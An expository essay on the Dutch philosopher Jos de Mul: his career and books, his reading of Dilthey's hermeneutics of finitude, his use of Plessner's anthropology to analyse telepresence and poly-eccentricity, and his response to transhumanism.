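# Jos de Mul: the career and thought of a Dutch philosopher of culture and technology

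## Education, posts and main books

Jos de Mul (born 1956) is a Dutch philosopher who writes about culture, technology and human nature. He held the chair of philosophical anthropology at Erasmus University Rotterdam from 1994 until he retired in 2022. He wrote his doctoral thesis on Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), the German philosopher who asked how people come to understand history and one another. His later work is about cyberspace, biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

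De Mul's study of computers is related to his work on Dilthey, who held that people get to know themselves through what they make and leave behind, such as letters, laws, buildings and works of art. Much of what people now leave behind is stored in databases, and software sorts it and returns it to them. A philosopher who wants to know how humans understand their own lives therefore has a reason to study computers. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Jos de Mul*, a short profile from his time as a visitor in Princeton, lists the effect of information technology on worldview and self-understanding as one of his main themes. De Mul put the idea more bluntly in the title of a 2022 magazine essay, "Help, ik ben een database" ("Help, I am a database").

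### Hermeneutics and philosophical anthropology

Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. Suppose a friend answers a long message with the single word "fine". To tell whether she is content or offended, the reader has to consider how she usually writes and what they quarrelled about last month, because a dictionary won't settle it. Her answer may in turn change the reader's view of the quarrel. Hermeneutics began with difficult texts, above all scripture and law, where interpretation works the same way on a larger scale. Dilthey widened it to cover actions, institutions and whole lives.

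Philosophical anthropology asks what kind of being a human is, and has little to do with the fieldwork usually associated with anthropology. For example, a physiologist can explain why a person who has not eaten since dawn wants food, and a historian of religion can explain the rules of a fast, but neither explains how the same creature can be hungry and decline to eat on principle. Philosophical anthropologists start from such facts and draw on both biology and the humanities to explain them. The field took shape in Germany in the 1920s with Max Scheler and Helmuth Plessner, and Arnold Gehlen joined them later. Of the three, Plessner matters most for de Mul.

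His work combines the two fields because each leaves open a question that the other addresses. Hermeneutics describes how people interpret, but it does not explain why humans need to interpret themselves when other animals seem not to.

### Studies and the Rotterdam chair

De Mul studied philosophy in Utrecht and Amsterdam and took his doctorate at the University of Nijmegen in 1993. According to Next Nature's *Jos de Mul*, he received it cum laude, a distinction few Dutch doctoral candidates earn. By then he had published a book on Romanticism and begun to publish on Dilthey. The bibliography at sdvig press includes a 1991 article on Dilthey's "narrative model of human development". According to its subtitle, the article reconsiders the model in the light of Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer, the two philosophers who did most to change hermeneutics after Dilthey's death.

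He moved to the Rotterdam chair a year after the doctorate and kept it for twenty-eight years. The chair was in Philosophical Anthropology and its History, and he also headed the philosophy department's section Philosophy of Man and Culture, according to FreeTechBooks' *Jos de Mul* and Open Design Now's *Jos de Mul*, an author profile for a book on design. Erasmus University Rotterdam's biography of him also uses the chair's name. Amsterdam University Press' *Jos de Mul* instead calls him professor of "Philosophy of Man and Culture", and *Notes on Contributors* (2013), which accompanied a collection of essays on aesthetics, gives him much the same title.

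In Rotterdam he was also scientific director of the research institute Philosophy of Information and Communication Technology (φICT). His work on computers therefore had its own institute, alongside his chair, whose name referred to an older German tradition.

He was a visiting professor at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, Fudan University in Shanghai and Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto. The Kyoto post probably came last, since the 2013 *Notes on Contributors* already lists Michigan and Fudan, while Japan first appears in later profiles, such as Eidos' *Jos de Mul* from 2020. He was also a member of the Program in Interdisciplinary Studies at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton during a fall term, and Next Nature calls him a regular visitor there. All four of his English-language monographs also exist in Chinese.

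From 2005 to 2011 de Mul was vice-president of the Helmuth Plessner Society, the German association for the study of Plessner's work. Plessner had to leave Germany in 1933 because of his Jewish family background. He taught in Groningen until 1943 and again from 1946 to 1952, and influenced a generation of Dutch philosophers. De Mul has helped keep that influence alive, and since 2008 he has been one of the series editors of the *International Yearbook of Philosophical Anthropology*. He edited *Plessner's Philosophical Anthropology* (2014), the first substantial introduction to Plessner in English, which has been free to read since it was reissued in 2025. He also wrote the introduction to the Dutch translation of Carola Dietze's biography, *Helmuth Plessner, leven en werk* (2015).

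### President of the International Association for Aesthetics

De Mul's third field is aesthetics, the philosophy of art and beauty. His most prominent office was in this field, as president of the International Association for Aesthetics (IAA) from 2007 to 2010. He succeeded the German philosopher Heinz Paetzold and was followed by the American Curtis Carter.

The IAA is a federation of learned societies. Its members are thirty national and regional societies and several hundred individual scholars, according to *IAA*, an entry on the website of CIPSH, an international council for the humanities. It issues a newsletter and yearbooks, organises international congresses, and seeks institutional recognition for aesthetics as a field of study in its own right. Its congresses go back to Berlin in 1913, but a self-appointed committee ran them for most of the century. Ranta (2010) explains in *The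 XVIIIth International Congress of Aesthetics* that the association got a constitution and election rules only in 1988.

When De Mul took office, the association was becoming less centred on Europe. Before 2001, every congress except the one in Montreal in 1984 had been held in Europe; the next four were in Tokyo, Rio de Janeiro, Ankara and Beijing. In 2009, midway through his term, an international conference in Amsterdam was devoted to what this shift meant for the theory of art. De Mul and Renée van de Vall of Maastricht University edited fourteen of the papers as *Gimme Shelter. Global Discourses in Aesthetics* (2013), volume 15 of the association's yearbook. Lists of his work often date the book to 2011 because that is its year in the series, but Amsterdam University Press published it in January 2013.

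The title comes from a Rolling Stones song of the Vietnam War years. De Mul and van de Vall use it to refer both to the violence with which globalisation spreads and mixes cultures and to the wish to take shelter from it in a local culture. They argue that a tradition gives people a place from which to approach other traditions, and that people should use their own roots to interpret the changes around them rather than hide from them. They see human fragility as common to all cultures, and think art at its best can carry the experience of it "from one shelter to the other". This idea is close to the concern with human limits in de Mul's book on Dilthey.

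The contributors do not all agree. Stefan Deines argues that there are proper standards for judging art but that each culture has its own, so a viewer needs to know a work's background and have a trained sense of how to respond to it. Liliana Coutinho defends Immanuel Kant's claim that a judgement of taste appeals to everyone, though she treats this universality as a guiding assumption, not a fact about people. The second half of the book is about particular cases, including Tehran's murals since the 1979 revolution and the career of the Chinese artist Xu Bing.

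The congress that closed his term met at Peking University in August 2010. The IAA organised it with the university and the city's education commission. Most of the preparation must have taken place during de Mul's term, although China Daily's *Int'l Aesthetics Congress embraces cultural diversity* (2010) already names Carter as president. Ranta counts as many as a thousand active participants, compared with about four hundred in Ankara three years before. He also reports that most of the Chinese papers had no English translation, so many foreign visitors could not follow them. The list of ten topics began with Western and non-Western aesthetics and ended with information technology and cyberspace. De Mul worked on both subjects, but it is unclear how far he shaped the list.

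### The main books

De Mul wrote his main books in Dutch first. The table gives the year of the original and of the English edition.

| Dutch original | English edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Het romantische verlangen in (post)moderne kunst en filosofie* (1990) | *Romantic Desire in (Post)Modern Art and Philosophy* (1999) | Why modern culture swings between enthusiasm and irony |
| *De tragedie van de eindigheid* (1993) | *The Tragedy of Finitude: Dilthey's Hermeneutics of Life* (2004) | Dilthey as a philosopher of the limits of human life and understanding |
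| *Cyberspace Odyssee* (2002) | *Cyberspace Odyssey: Towards a Virtual Ontology and Anthropology* (2010) | What computers and virtual worlds do to human existence |
| *De domesticatie van het noodlot* (2006) | *Destiny Domesticated: The Rebirth of Tragedy out of the Spirit of Technology* (2014) | The attempt to tame fate with technology, and its tragic side |
| *Kunstmatig van nature: Onderweg naar Homo sapiens 3.0* (2014) | None; the title means "Artificial by nature" | Humans as technological beings from the start, and what may come after them |

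The English editions appeared eight to eleven years after the Dutch originals, which can mislead readers who know only the translations. *Cyberspace Odyssey* is dated 2010, when social media were already part of daily life, but the Dutch original came out in 2002, two years before Facebook was founded. De Mul had already published it in Dutch when *The Tragedy of Finitude* appeared in English in 2004.

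Erasmus University Rotterdam's biography of de Mul gives the subtitle of his Dilthey book as "Dilthey's Hermeneutics of Finitude". The correct form is "Hermeneutics of Life", which Eidos and most other listings use.

The first book, *Romantic Desire in (Post)modern Art and Philosophy* (1999), differs somewhat from the rest because technology is not yet the subject. In it, de Mul traces the tension between modern enthusiasm and postmodern irony through philosophers such as Friedrich Nietzsche and Jacques Derrida, painters such as René Magritte and composers from Arnold Schönberg to Steve Reich. He describes a culture that cannot settle for either. The idea of a longing that meets a limit and persists returns in the later books, where the longing is often for control.

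The books on technology found readers well beyond the universities. Boom's *Jos de Mul*, a note from his Dutch publisher, lists a sixth printing of *Cyberspace Odyssee* in 2010 and a fifth of *De domesticatie van het noodlot* in 2014. *Cyberspace Odyssee* won the Socrates cup (Socratesbeker), a Dutch prize for philosophy books. *Kunstmatig van nature* was the official essay of the Month of Philosophy, a yearly Dutch campaign that commissions a short book for the general public. It reached a third printing in 2024, ten years after it was published.

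### Work since retirement

De Mul retired from his chair in 2022 but still lectures at the Dutch School of Public Administration in The Hague, which trains senior officials, and supervises several doctoral students. Erasmus University Rotterdam counts thirty-five completed doctorates under his supervision but links to a list of thirty-six theses.

He continues to write for Dutch newspapers and weeklies, especially *De Groene Amsterdammer*. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he and the philosopher Julien Kloeg published "De mens als open vraag" ("The human being as an open question") there, an essay on Europe's dilemma over war. "De storm die over de aarde woedt" ("The storm that rages over the earth", 2023), on human responsibility, defends what he calls tragic humanism. His academic writing still focuses on technology. "Metaphors we nudge by" (2023), a chapter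 written with James Katz, Katie Schiepers and Juliet Floyd, examines how predictive algorithms affect the way people understand themselves.

De Mul's most recent title is *Macht en menselijke natuur* ("Power and human nature"), which appeared in 2026 under the names of Jan Vorstenbosch, Kloeg and de Mul. It is almost certainly a Dutch edition of Plessner's 1931 essay *Macht und menschliche Natur*, though the university's listing mentions only the three Dutch philosophers. The titles match word for word. Vorstenbosch had already translated, introduced and annotated another of Plessner's political works, *Grenzen van de gemeenschap* (2021), and de Mul and Kloeg gave a joint lecture in 2022 on the presence of the jurist Carl Schmitt in Plessner's political writings. In the essay, published in English as *Political Anthropology*, Plessner asks whether politics, understood as a struggle for power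 between groups and states, belongs to the essence of being human. His answer draws heavily on Dilthey.

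## Dilthey, finitude and the work of interpretation

### Kant's question, asked of history

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) Immanuel Kant asked what makes knowledge of nature possible. He answered that the mind supplies part of what it knows. People perceive things in space and time and connect events as causes and effects. They cannot have learned this from experience, because without it they would have no orderly experience to learn from. Philosophers call such conditions a priori. Kant took them to be the same for all human beings at all times.

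Dilthey asked the same question about historical knowledge in his Critique of Historical Reason, a project he never finished. A historian who asks why Luther refused to recant is trying to understand what recanting would have meant to him, rather than to find a law from which the refusal follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) describes his view that natural scientists mainly explain by causal laws, while scholars in the human sciences, from literary history to economics, mainly try to understand. He allowed for causal laws within a single field, such as economic growth, but not for a law of history as a whole.

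For decades, few readers could see how far Dilthey had developed his philosophy. In *Romantisch verlangen of reformatorisch elan*, a review of de Mul's thesis for the Dutch journal *Krisis*, Keulartz (1994) reports that Dilthey left three filing cabinets with more than 100,000 handwritten pages. He had published much of his other work anonymously or under a pseudonym. Editors began a collected edition in 1914, and the volumes that matter most to de Mul came out from 1977 onwards. One contains drafts for the second part of the *Introduction to the Human Sciences*. Dilthey had published only the first part, in 1883. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary, *Jos de Mul. The Tragedy of Finitude. Dilthey's Hermeneutics of Life*, this new material is why Dilthey's whole philosophy needed another reading.

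De Mul reads Dilthey's theory of method as resting on an ontology, an account of what human life is, that Dilthey never fully spelled out. De Mul reconstructs it from two changes Dilthey made to Kant's philosophy.

The first difference is that Kant's knower only thinks, while Dilthey's also wants and feels. On Dilthey's account, for example, people know there is a world outside them because they feel it resist what they are trying to do, as when they push against a stuck door, rather than by inferring it from their sensations. He therefore added "categories of life", such as meaning, value and purpose, to the formal categories of logic.

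The second change makes the conditions of experience historical. "Against Kant's timeless a priori he sets a historical a priori", de Mul writes, in a passage that Stolorow (2012) quotes in *The Historicity of the A Priori*, a review for *Human Studies*. For example, a fourteenth-century preacher who took the plague for a punishment could sensibly look for its cause by asking who had sinned. A modern epidemiologist no longer recognises that question as one about causes, because what counts as an explanation has changed. A philosopher who wants to know the conditions of experience must therefore study history as well as reflect. Álvarez Solís (2006), in *Jos de Mul, The Tragedy of Finitude. Dilthey's Hermeneutics of Life*, adapts a line of Kant's to say that philosophy without historical research is empty and history without philosophical reflection is blind.

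De Mul accepts that if every framework is historical, Dilthey's must be too. He separates the general claim that experience always has some developing structure from the particular structures of each age, and grants that even the general claim has a history. The claim can still be true, since people can discover a truth at a particular date. But Dilthey can no longer claim timeless validity for his own theory, having denied it to Kant's.

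### Lived experience, expression and understanding

Dilthey at first hoped to describe the structure of a life from inner experience. Critics such as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus attacked his reliance on introspection, and after 1900 he conceded that introspection can reveal only a limited amount. He then worked with a cycle of three elements. Lived experience (*Erlebnis*) is life as someone undergoes it, with thought, will and feeling still together. Expression (*Ausdruck*) gives that experience an outward form, such as a gesture, a letter or a building. Understanding (*Verstehen*) works back from the expression to its meaning. An expression may contain more than its maker was aware of because, in Dilthey's words, it "draws from depths not illuminated by consciousness".

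Suppose a surgeon collapses from exhaustion at forty-five. Until then she has seen her life as a steady rise, with her appointment as head of department at thirty-six as the high point. She cannot check this story by looking inward, because later events have coloured her memory of that year. But her sister has kept her letters, in which she cancels three holidays and jokes that she has forgotten what her kitchen looks like. She meant the joke as a boast, but she now reads it as the first sign of trouble and sees the appointment as the beginning of her collapse. This new reading changes how she lives, and she gives up the post and tells her friends why. Her resignation and her explanation are new expressions, which she may read differently at sixty.

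Dilthey's categories of value, purpose and meaning fit the case. He tied value to what a person feels in the present, purpose to the future, and meaning to the relation between past and present. So the meaning of the appointment can change although the event cannot. The letters limit what the surgeon can plausibly say, but she has to supply the link between the appointment and the collapse herself, because it isn't in any of them. De Mul describes Dilthey's model of human development as narrative partly because it takes imagination to bring out a meaning that was only implicit. Dilthey also warned against treating the early years of a life as mere means to the later ones. If the surgeon decided that her thirties were only a prelude to her breakdown, she would repeat the mistake of her first story.

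### Why finitude is tragic

The surgeon will never reach a final reading of her life, because she would have to stand outside it. Historians and philosophers can't reach a final reading of their own age for the same reason. Finitude means that human beings have limited time, see from a particular place, and can know and do only so much.

De Mul calls finitude tragic because philosophers keep wanting knowledge that is valid for everyone at all times, even though historical study shows them that every attempt to get it belongs to its own time. As Stolorow recounts, Dilthey aimed at the "euthanasia" of metaphysics (the attempt to know reality as a whole), but held that the desire for metaphysics is part of human nature. This desire is the longing de Mul described in his book on Romanticism, here directed at knowledge.

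Dilthey distinguished three recurring types of world-view that conflict with one another. Naturalists derive everything from what can be known about nature, idealists of freedom insist that the will is sovereign, and objective idealists see reality as a harmonious whole. He found no neutral way to rank them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ethics drew him to the idealism of freedom and his taste in art to objective idealism.

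De Mul also uses finitude to relate Dilthey to his successors. Martin Heidegger took over much from Dilthey but complained that he had never asked what it means for life to "be", and had confused this ontological question with factual ones. De Mul agrees that Dilthey should have distinguished them better, but he denies that they can be separated as completely as Heidegger wished, and finds Heidegger's "Being" no less ambiguous than Dilthey's "life". Hans-Georg Gadamer accused Dilthey of wanting a sterile, objective copy of past meanings. De Mul replies that by objectivity in the human sciences Dilthey meant that others can examine the same object. Dilthey never equated it with general validity, since he knew that interpreters bring their own point of view. Dilthey and Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher who denied that texts have a settled meaning, share a strong sense of how limited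 understanding is. But de Mul objects that Derrida leaves too little room for what signs refer to and for the individual who interprets them.

### What the reviewers objected to

Keulartz thought the book could rank with the best work on Dilthey, but argued that its portrait of him was one-sided. He says de Mul defends Dilthey against Heidegger but still interprets him in Heidegger's terms. De Mul looks for an ontology of life and says little about method and the theory of knowledge, which were central to Dilthey's project. Keulartz also thinks de Mul neglects Dilthey's zeal for reform, letting it disappear behind romantic longing. Dilthey hoped that the human sciences would help society reflect on its past and find a way out of its crisis, and feared that mere technical control would otherwise take their place. Keulartz finds society missing from the portrait too, although Dilthey's idea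 of "interaction" influenced the sociologist Georg Simmel and, through him, Max Weber.

The charge of neglect is largely fair. None of the book's nine chapters has society as its main subject, though Dilthey wrote at length about law, the state and voluntary associations. Nelson, in *Interpreting Dilthey*, a 2019 collection of essays, warns against judging Dilthey by the standards of Heidegger and Gadamer, who imposed an ontological approach on a thinker deeply engaged with the empirical research of his day. De Mul could reply that he chose his emphasis openly, since he states early in the book that the importance of Dilthey's hermeneutics lies "first and foremost" in its implicit ontology. That justifies his choice of subject, but readers who want a full account of Dilthey will need other books too.

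Keulartz's last and deeper objection is that psychology remained primary for Dilthey to the end, because by "life" he always meant conscious life. De Mul has a stronger defence here. In 1910 Dilthey wrote that a play expresses a structure separable from the processes in the poet's mind, and he wanted interpreters to turn to an author's psychology only as a last resort. De Mul later contributed a chapter on Dilthey and biology to Nelson's collection. Pozzo (2020) reports in his review of the volume, *Interpreting Dilthey*, that de Mul shows that Dilthey placed biology between the natural and the human sciences, and treats him as a forerunner of theories on which thinking depends on the living body. The chapter makes it hard to maintain that Dilthey only ever meant conscious life, but it does not remove Keulartz's main evidence, which is that lived experience remains central in the late writings.

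Stolorow, a psychoanalyst, raised no real objection. He called the book "magnificent" and found its theme timely in an age of terrorism and global warming. He left Dilthey's psychology out of his review because he considered it less important philosophically, so he did not address the point Keulartz had pressed hardest. Álvarez Solís was more critical, and found it debatable to reconstruct Dilthey's thought as if an author's original intention could be recovered. De Mul had anticipated this objection, and treats such a reconstruction as an ideal that guides research but is never reached.

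The American theologian Peter Leithart objects on Christian grounds in *Tragedy of Finitude*, a short 2004 note in First Things that is otherwise full of praise. He argues that philosophers from Kant to Derrida wrongly treat change and transience as features of a world designed to frustrate people, and he blames "a faulty doctrine of creation". In his view, if God made the world and it is good, then change and transience are good too.

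In *Horizons of Hermeneutics*, de Mul (2011) does not mention Leithart but offers material for an answer to him. He argues that a limited point of view both hinders understanding and makes it possible, since someone with no standpoint would understand nothing. Of the interpreter's endless task he writes that "having no end also means having a future". De Mul can therefore agree that finitude has a good side and still call it tragic, because the tragedy lies in the clash between the limit and the desire to pass beyond it. The two men still disagree about that desire, since a Christian may expect God to fulfil it and de Mul does not.

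### Horizons between Europe and China

The 2011 article applies this view of finitude to encounters between cultures. Its central image is the horizon, which moves with a walker but never goes away. De Mul distinguishes three kinds of interpretation by what happens to the interpreter's horizon, and tests each on Western encounters with Chinese writing and thought.

The first is a widening of horizons, which de Mul associates with Dilthey. The interpreter reconstructs what a foreign text or custom means to the people it belongs to and so enlarges her own world. But she risks measuring everything by what she already knows. In 1668 the Englishman John Wilkins, who proposed a universal language, found "many considerable faults" in Chinese characters, including that they did not resemble the things they stood for. G. W. F. Hegel later blamed the script for the supposed vagueness of spoken Chinese.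 Both took the alphabet as their standard. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz admired the characters because readers could understand them whatever language they spoke. But de Mul argues that he too saw in them what he was looking for, a step towards the universal language that Christian scholars had long dreamed of.

Gadamer's alternative is a fusion of horizons. He modelled it on conversation, in which two partners discuss a subject, develop a common language for it, and are both changed. De Mul finds this attractive but thinks it overlooks inequality. Chinese and Western philosophers usually talk to each other in English, and each language implies its own view of the world. He cites the sinologist Chad Hansen, who argued that classical Chinese nouns work like "water" rather than "chair". If so, Chinese thinkers had less reason to ask Plato's question of how separate things can share one form.

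Leibniz is again the main example. He had developed a way of writing all numbers with 0 and 1, and he recognised the same pattern in the sixty-four figures of broken and unbroken lines in the *I Ching*, the ancient Chinese book of divination. He credited the book but declared that the Chinese had lost the meaning of the figures, perhaps more than a thousand years earlier, and that the true explanation now had to come from Europeans. De Mul calls this a "rather violent appropriation". Mehmel, a philosopher at Warwick, argues that Gadamer's theory can avoid such results and respect the other person's difference, provided that one distinguishes a dialogue with a person from a dialogue with a text, which Gadamer failed to do.

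The third kind is Derrida's, which de Mul calls a dissemination of horizons. Any word can be quoted in a new setting, where it takes on a new meaning, and no setting is final. Refusing to fix what someone means can therefore be a form of respect. Cultures borrow in a similar way. The tulip, an emblem of the Netherlands, came from Turkey and Afghanistan. (De Mul's other example, that Marco Polo brought pasta to Italy from China, is a legend.) But Derrida was wrong about China. He reversed an old prejudice by praising Chinese writing as proof of a civilisation outside "all logocentrism", by which he meant the Western habit of locating truth in speech and ranking writing below it. De Mul points out that many Chinese characters have phonetic elements, and that the sixth-century critic Liu Hsieh also derived writing from speech.

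De Mul concludes that the three kinds are irreconcilable "in the strictest sense", but that people practise them all at once and each presupposes the others. He had ended his book on Dilthey with much the same thought, modelled on the theory of world-views. The two parts of this conclusion seem at first to conflict, because it is odd for practices to depend on one another if the ideas behind them cannot all be true.

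De Mul's own treatment of Leibniz readily confirms the practical half of this claim. To show that Leibniz appropriated the *I Ching*, de Mul has to reconstruct what Leibniz was trying to do. He also recognises that the encounter produced something new, and he refuses to accept the European explanation as final.

The theoretical half needs qualifying. Dilthey and Gadamer exclude each other only if each is taken to describe all of understanding, and de Mul himself argues that even a fusion of horizons requires some reconstruction. Derrida is harder to fit in, because if the meaning of a text is always undecidable, it is unclear how anyone could misread it, yet de Mul says plainly that Derrida misread Chinese writing. Here de Mul agrees with Dilthey that an interpretation can be wrong even if no interpretation is ever complete.

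De Mul also doubts that horizons are as closed as the image suggests. A cab driver in Beijing may have more in common with one in Berlin than with a professor in his own city, and parents anywhere can understand the grief of others who have lost a child. Migration, trade and computer networks mix horizons further, until culture comes to resemble a database whose elements people keep recombining. He does not expect anyone to escape their own standpoint altogether, but he hopes people will recognise that they judge from one and take this into account. He calls this "reflective ethnocentrism", a phrase he borrows from the sinologist Karl-Heinz Pohl.

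## From understanding life to remaking it: information technology and biotechnology

### From Dilthey to Plessner

Leibniz misread the *I Ching*, but he was right to assume that somebody had meant something by it. It is harder to say whether people can understand a dog, a tree or a cell in a similar way, and Dilthey usually thought they could not. He wrote in 1883 that nature is mute to us, and in a late work that a tree can never have meaning. In a chapter for Damböck and Lessing's *Dilthey als Wissenschaftsphilosoph* (2016), de Mul shows that Dilthey wavered. In a manuscript of 1892–93, Dilthey found the same structure of life throughout the animal and human world, and he wanted to widen his psychology into a biology. De Mul sides with this bolder view. He writes that when his dog invites him to play, he understands what it intends without having to relive what goes on in its head.

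Plessner had studied medicine and zoology before philosophy. In his main work, *The Levels of the Organic and Man* (1928), he quotes Dilthey's principle that only "life understands life" and extends it to organisms of every kind. A biochemist who studies how a cell feeds itself must first recognise the cell as alive, and Plessner thought she can do so only because she is alive herself. He did not conclude that life contains some special force. Kant had predicted that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass, but by 1964 Plessner accepted that chemists might one day build a structure capable of heredity. He held only that biochemistry explains how matter carries out the functions of life but leaves open what a living thing is.

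Plessner looked for a material a priori, the conditions in the living body that make a form of life possible. Dilthey had made Kant's conditions of experience historical, and Plessner made them bodily. De Mul also reads Plessner as a philosopher of finitude. Heidegger started from finitude in time, the knowledge that one will die, whereas Plessner started from finitude in space, the fact that every living thing has a body with a boundary.

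### Plant, animal and human

A living body, unlike a stone, maintains its own boundary and controls what crosses it. A cell's membrane, for example, lets food in and waste out. Plessner calls a living thing's relation to its boundary its positionality, and he distinguishes three main forms.

Plessner calls the plant's form open. A plant takes in light and water and responds to its surroundings, but it has no centre from which to direct the exchange. An animal has a centre in its nervous system and experiences its surroundings from there. Plessner calls this form closed, or centric. A dog with a thorn in its paw feels the pain and licks the paw. A person with a thorn in her foot also feels pain, but she can wonder whether she is making a fuss and think about how she will tell her friends. She lives from a bodily centre while also standing outside it and relating to it. Plessner calls this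 eccentric positionality.

Plessner rejected Descartes's division of the world into thinking and extended substances, so "outside" does not refer to a second place or to a soul. He held that one living being appears as body or as mind depending on how one approaches it. De Mul accepts that other species, and in principle artificial beings, could also have the eccentric form.

Plessner's account explains why humans need to interpret themselves, which hermeneutics had not explained. A being that had no distance from itself would have nothing to interpret. The surgeon can reread her letters after her collapse because she can look at her own life as well as live it.

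### Three anthropological laws

Plessner drew three laws from the eccentric form. According to the law of natural artificiality, humans need culture and technology by nature. Because they stand at a distance from themselves, they have no ready-made way of living and have to create one. Arnold Gehlen explained technology by what the human body lacks, such as fur and reliable instincts, but Plessner thought that even humans with fur and natural weapons would need clothes, houses and laws. De Mul concludes that people have always been cyborgs, part organism and part technology, because a knife or a book becomes part of how its user moves and thinks. He sees many tools as a response to human finitude. Writing preserves knowledge after the people who had it die, and a telescope lets people see farther than they could with the naked eye.

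According to the law of mediated immediacy, people's contact with the world is both direct and mediated. A carpenter feels the nail directly, even though she feels it through her hand and a hammer. She attends to the nail, but she can also stop and consider the hammer. De Mul is more interested in the law's other claim, that the things people make gain some independence from their makers. Inventors partly discover what will work, and once a tool or custom is in use, it has effects that nobody intended.

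According to Plessner's law of the utopian standpoint, people keep longing for a home in which their distance from themselves would end. He thought no religion or political order could provide such a home. De Mul adds that many people now expect technology to provide one.

### Whether a further form is possible

Plessner believed the series ended with humans. "A further development beyond this point is impossible", he wrote, because the living thing has now got behind itself. De Mul rejects this in "Philosophical Anthropology 2.0", the closing chapter of the 2014 volume on Plessner. He thinks it naive, especially for a biologist, to suppose that four billion years of evolution have reached their highest possible stage in *Homo sapiens*.

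De Mul's main argument comes from Dilthey. If the conditions of experience have a history, then so do the bodily conditions that Plessner described, and conceptual reasoning alone can't show that this history is over. Only experience of later forms of life, organic or artificial, could show whether any form goes beyond the eccentric one. Here, de Mul says, Plessner slipped back into Kant's timeless a priori. Lolle Nauta, Plessner's student and later successor in Groningen, had already complained that his teacher compared forms of life without asking how they develop.

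De Mul thus partly agrees with the Marxist critics Max Horkheimer and Georg Lukács, who accused philosophical anthropology of treating human nature as fixed and so without a history. The charge does not fully fit Plessner, who held that humans have to make themselves and therefore have a history. But he did treat the eccentric form itself as unchangeable, and de Mul calls him, with some affection, an "anti-essentialist essentialist".

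Dilthey's argument removes Plessner's certainty but gives no example of a further form. Plessner could also reply that reflecting on one's own reflection only repeats a step humans have already taken. De Mul therefore needs a case in which the structure itself changes, and he takes one from information technology.

### Two centres of experience

In *Cyberspace Odyssey*, de Mul argues that information technology creates new ways of being present, and so changes the person who is present. Someone in a virtual world acts through an avatar, a figure that represents her on the screen. In telepresence, she acts in the ordinary world through a distant robot.

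De Mul analyses telepresence in Plessner's terms. Suppose an engineer on a ship operates a robot on the sea floor. She sees through its cameras, hears through its microphones and turns a valve with its hand. Her sight and hearing are now centred in the robot, while her sense of her own limbs remains on the ship, so she has two centres of experience. De Mul also thinks her eccentric position, the "outside" from which people relate to themselves, has changed. Until now it was only a relation, which he calls virtual, but the robot gives it a physical location. If the robot stood behind her chair, she could look at her own back. He calls this condition poly-eccentricity and warns that it may lead to dissociation.

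The doubling of the centre is the more convincing half of this analysis, since the engineer does see from one place and feel her body in another. But the robot's cameras give her another point from which to experience things, whereas eccentricity is the ability to relate to any such point. She knows that she is looking through a robot, and this knowledge is no more in the robot than in her chair.

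Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, takes up the idea in "Plessner and Technology", the chapter before de Mul's. He accepts poly-eccentricity but thinks it leaves out drugs, genetic intervention and brain implants, which can change how people relate to themselves. His example is a patient with Parkinson's disease whose doctors implanted electrodes deep in his brain. The current relieved his symptoms, but he also lost his inhibitions, started affairs and spent all his money, and he did not notice the change until the doctors switched the device off. Without it he was bedridden, and he eventually chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could keep the current on and have others protect him from what he would do under its influence. Verbeek says the man had to decide about his own freedom, and calls this condition meta-eccentricity.

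Verbeek argues that the new technologies stay within Plessner's framework, as radical variations on natural artificiality, rather than beginning a new stage of life. In his view, people have always shaped how they relate to themselves through their customs and their ideas about human beings, and implants make this more explicit and more drastic. He adds that becoming meta-eccentric will not stop humans from being human, just as becoming eccentric did not stop them from being animals.

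That comparison weakens his argument, because Plessner counted humans as a new level even though they remained animals. The engineer and the patient may likewise remain human and still begin something further. Verbeek's point about custom is stronger, since a man who asks his friends to keep him away from casinos is also arranging in advance what his later self can do.

Plessner's own criterion can settle the dispute. His levels differ in the kind of relation a living thing has to its boundary and its centre, so having more centres or greater control does not in itself make a new level. As long as the engineer can say that she sees the valve and that her neck hurts, a single person relates to both centres, and Plessner's description covers her. It would fail for a being that acted as one but did not have its experiences from a single standpoint. Psychologists could look for early signs of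 this in people who spend years working through a second body, by testing whether they perceive and act from both places at once or only switch quickly between them. So far Verbeek has the stronger argument about existing technology. De Mul is right that Plessner had no grounds for ruling out a further form, but Verbeek's case does not depend on ruling it out.

### Moravec and the uploaded mind

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed leaving the human body altogether. De Mul discusses him in the essay *Transhumanismo* (2001), which also exists in English as *Transhumanism*. Transhumanism is the movement to take humans beyond their present bodily and mental limits through technology. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a brain layer by layer, builds a computer simulation of everything that happens in it, and copies the program into a robot's artificial brain.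 He argued that the person would survive this, because the body's atoms are replaced over a lifetime anyway and the pattern is what makes someone the same person. People could then keep back-up copies of themselves, travel through computer networks to other planets, merge their minds with others, and perhaps do without bodies.

De Mul grants that transhumanism sometimes reads like an orgy of fantasies about control and that it revives the religious hope of immortality in secular form, but he thinks humanists have to answer it. He disagrees here with Harry Kunneman, then rector of the humanist university in Utrecht. Kunneman had criticised fellow humanists for dismissing postmodern critics as nihilists, but then dismissed the high-tech consumer culture of his own day in much the same way. De Mul objects that this culture is becoming dominant everywhere, so humanists must take a position on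 it. He adds that transhumanists appeal to an ideal humanists have long defended, unrestricted self-realisation, and that a transhumanist who asks why it should stop at eighty years of life, or at the human body, deserves a reason.

He also notes that some of the technology already existed in 2001, including cloning, pacemakers and electronic sense organs. The forecasts might prove wildly exaggerated, as those for artificial intelligence had in the 1950s and 1960s. He still takes the movement seriously, because he sees in it a tendency that belongs to human culture and perhaps to the evolution of life. This tendency is an extreme form of natural artificiality, in which people use technology to change the nature that gave rise to it.

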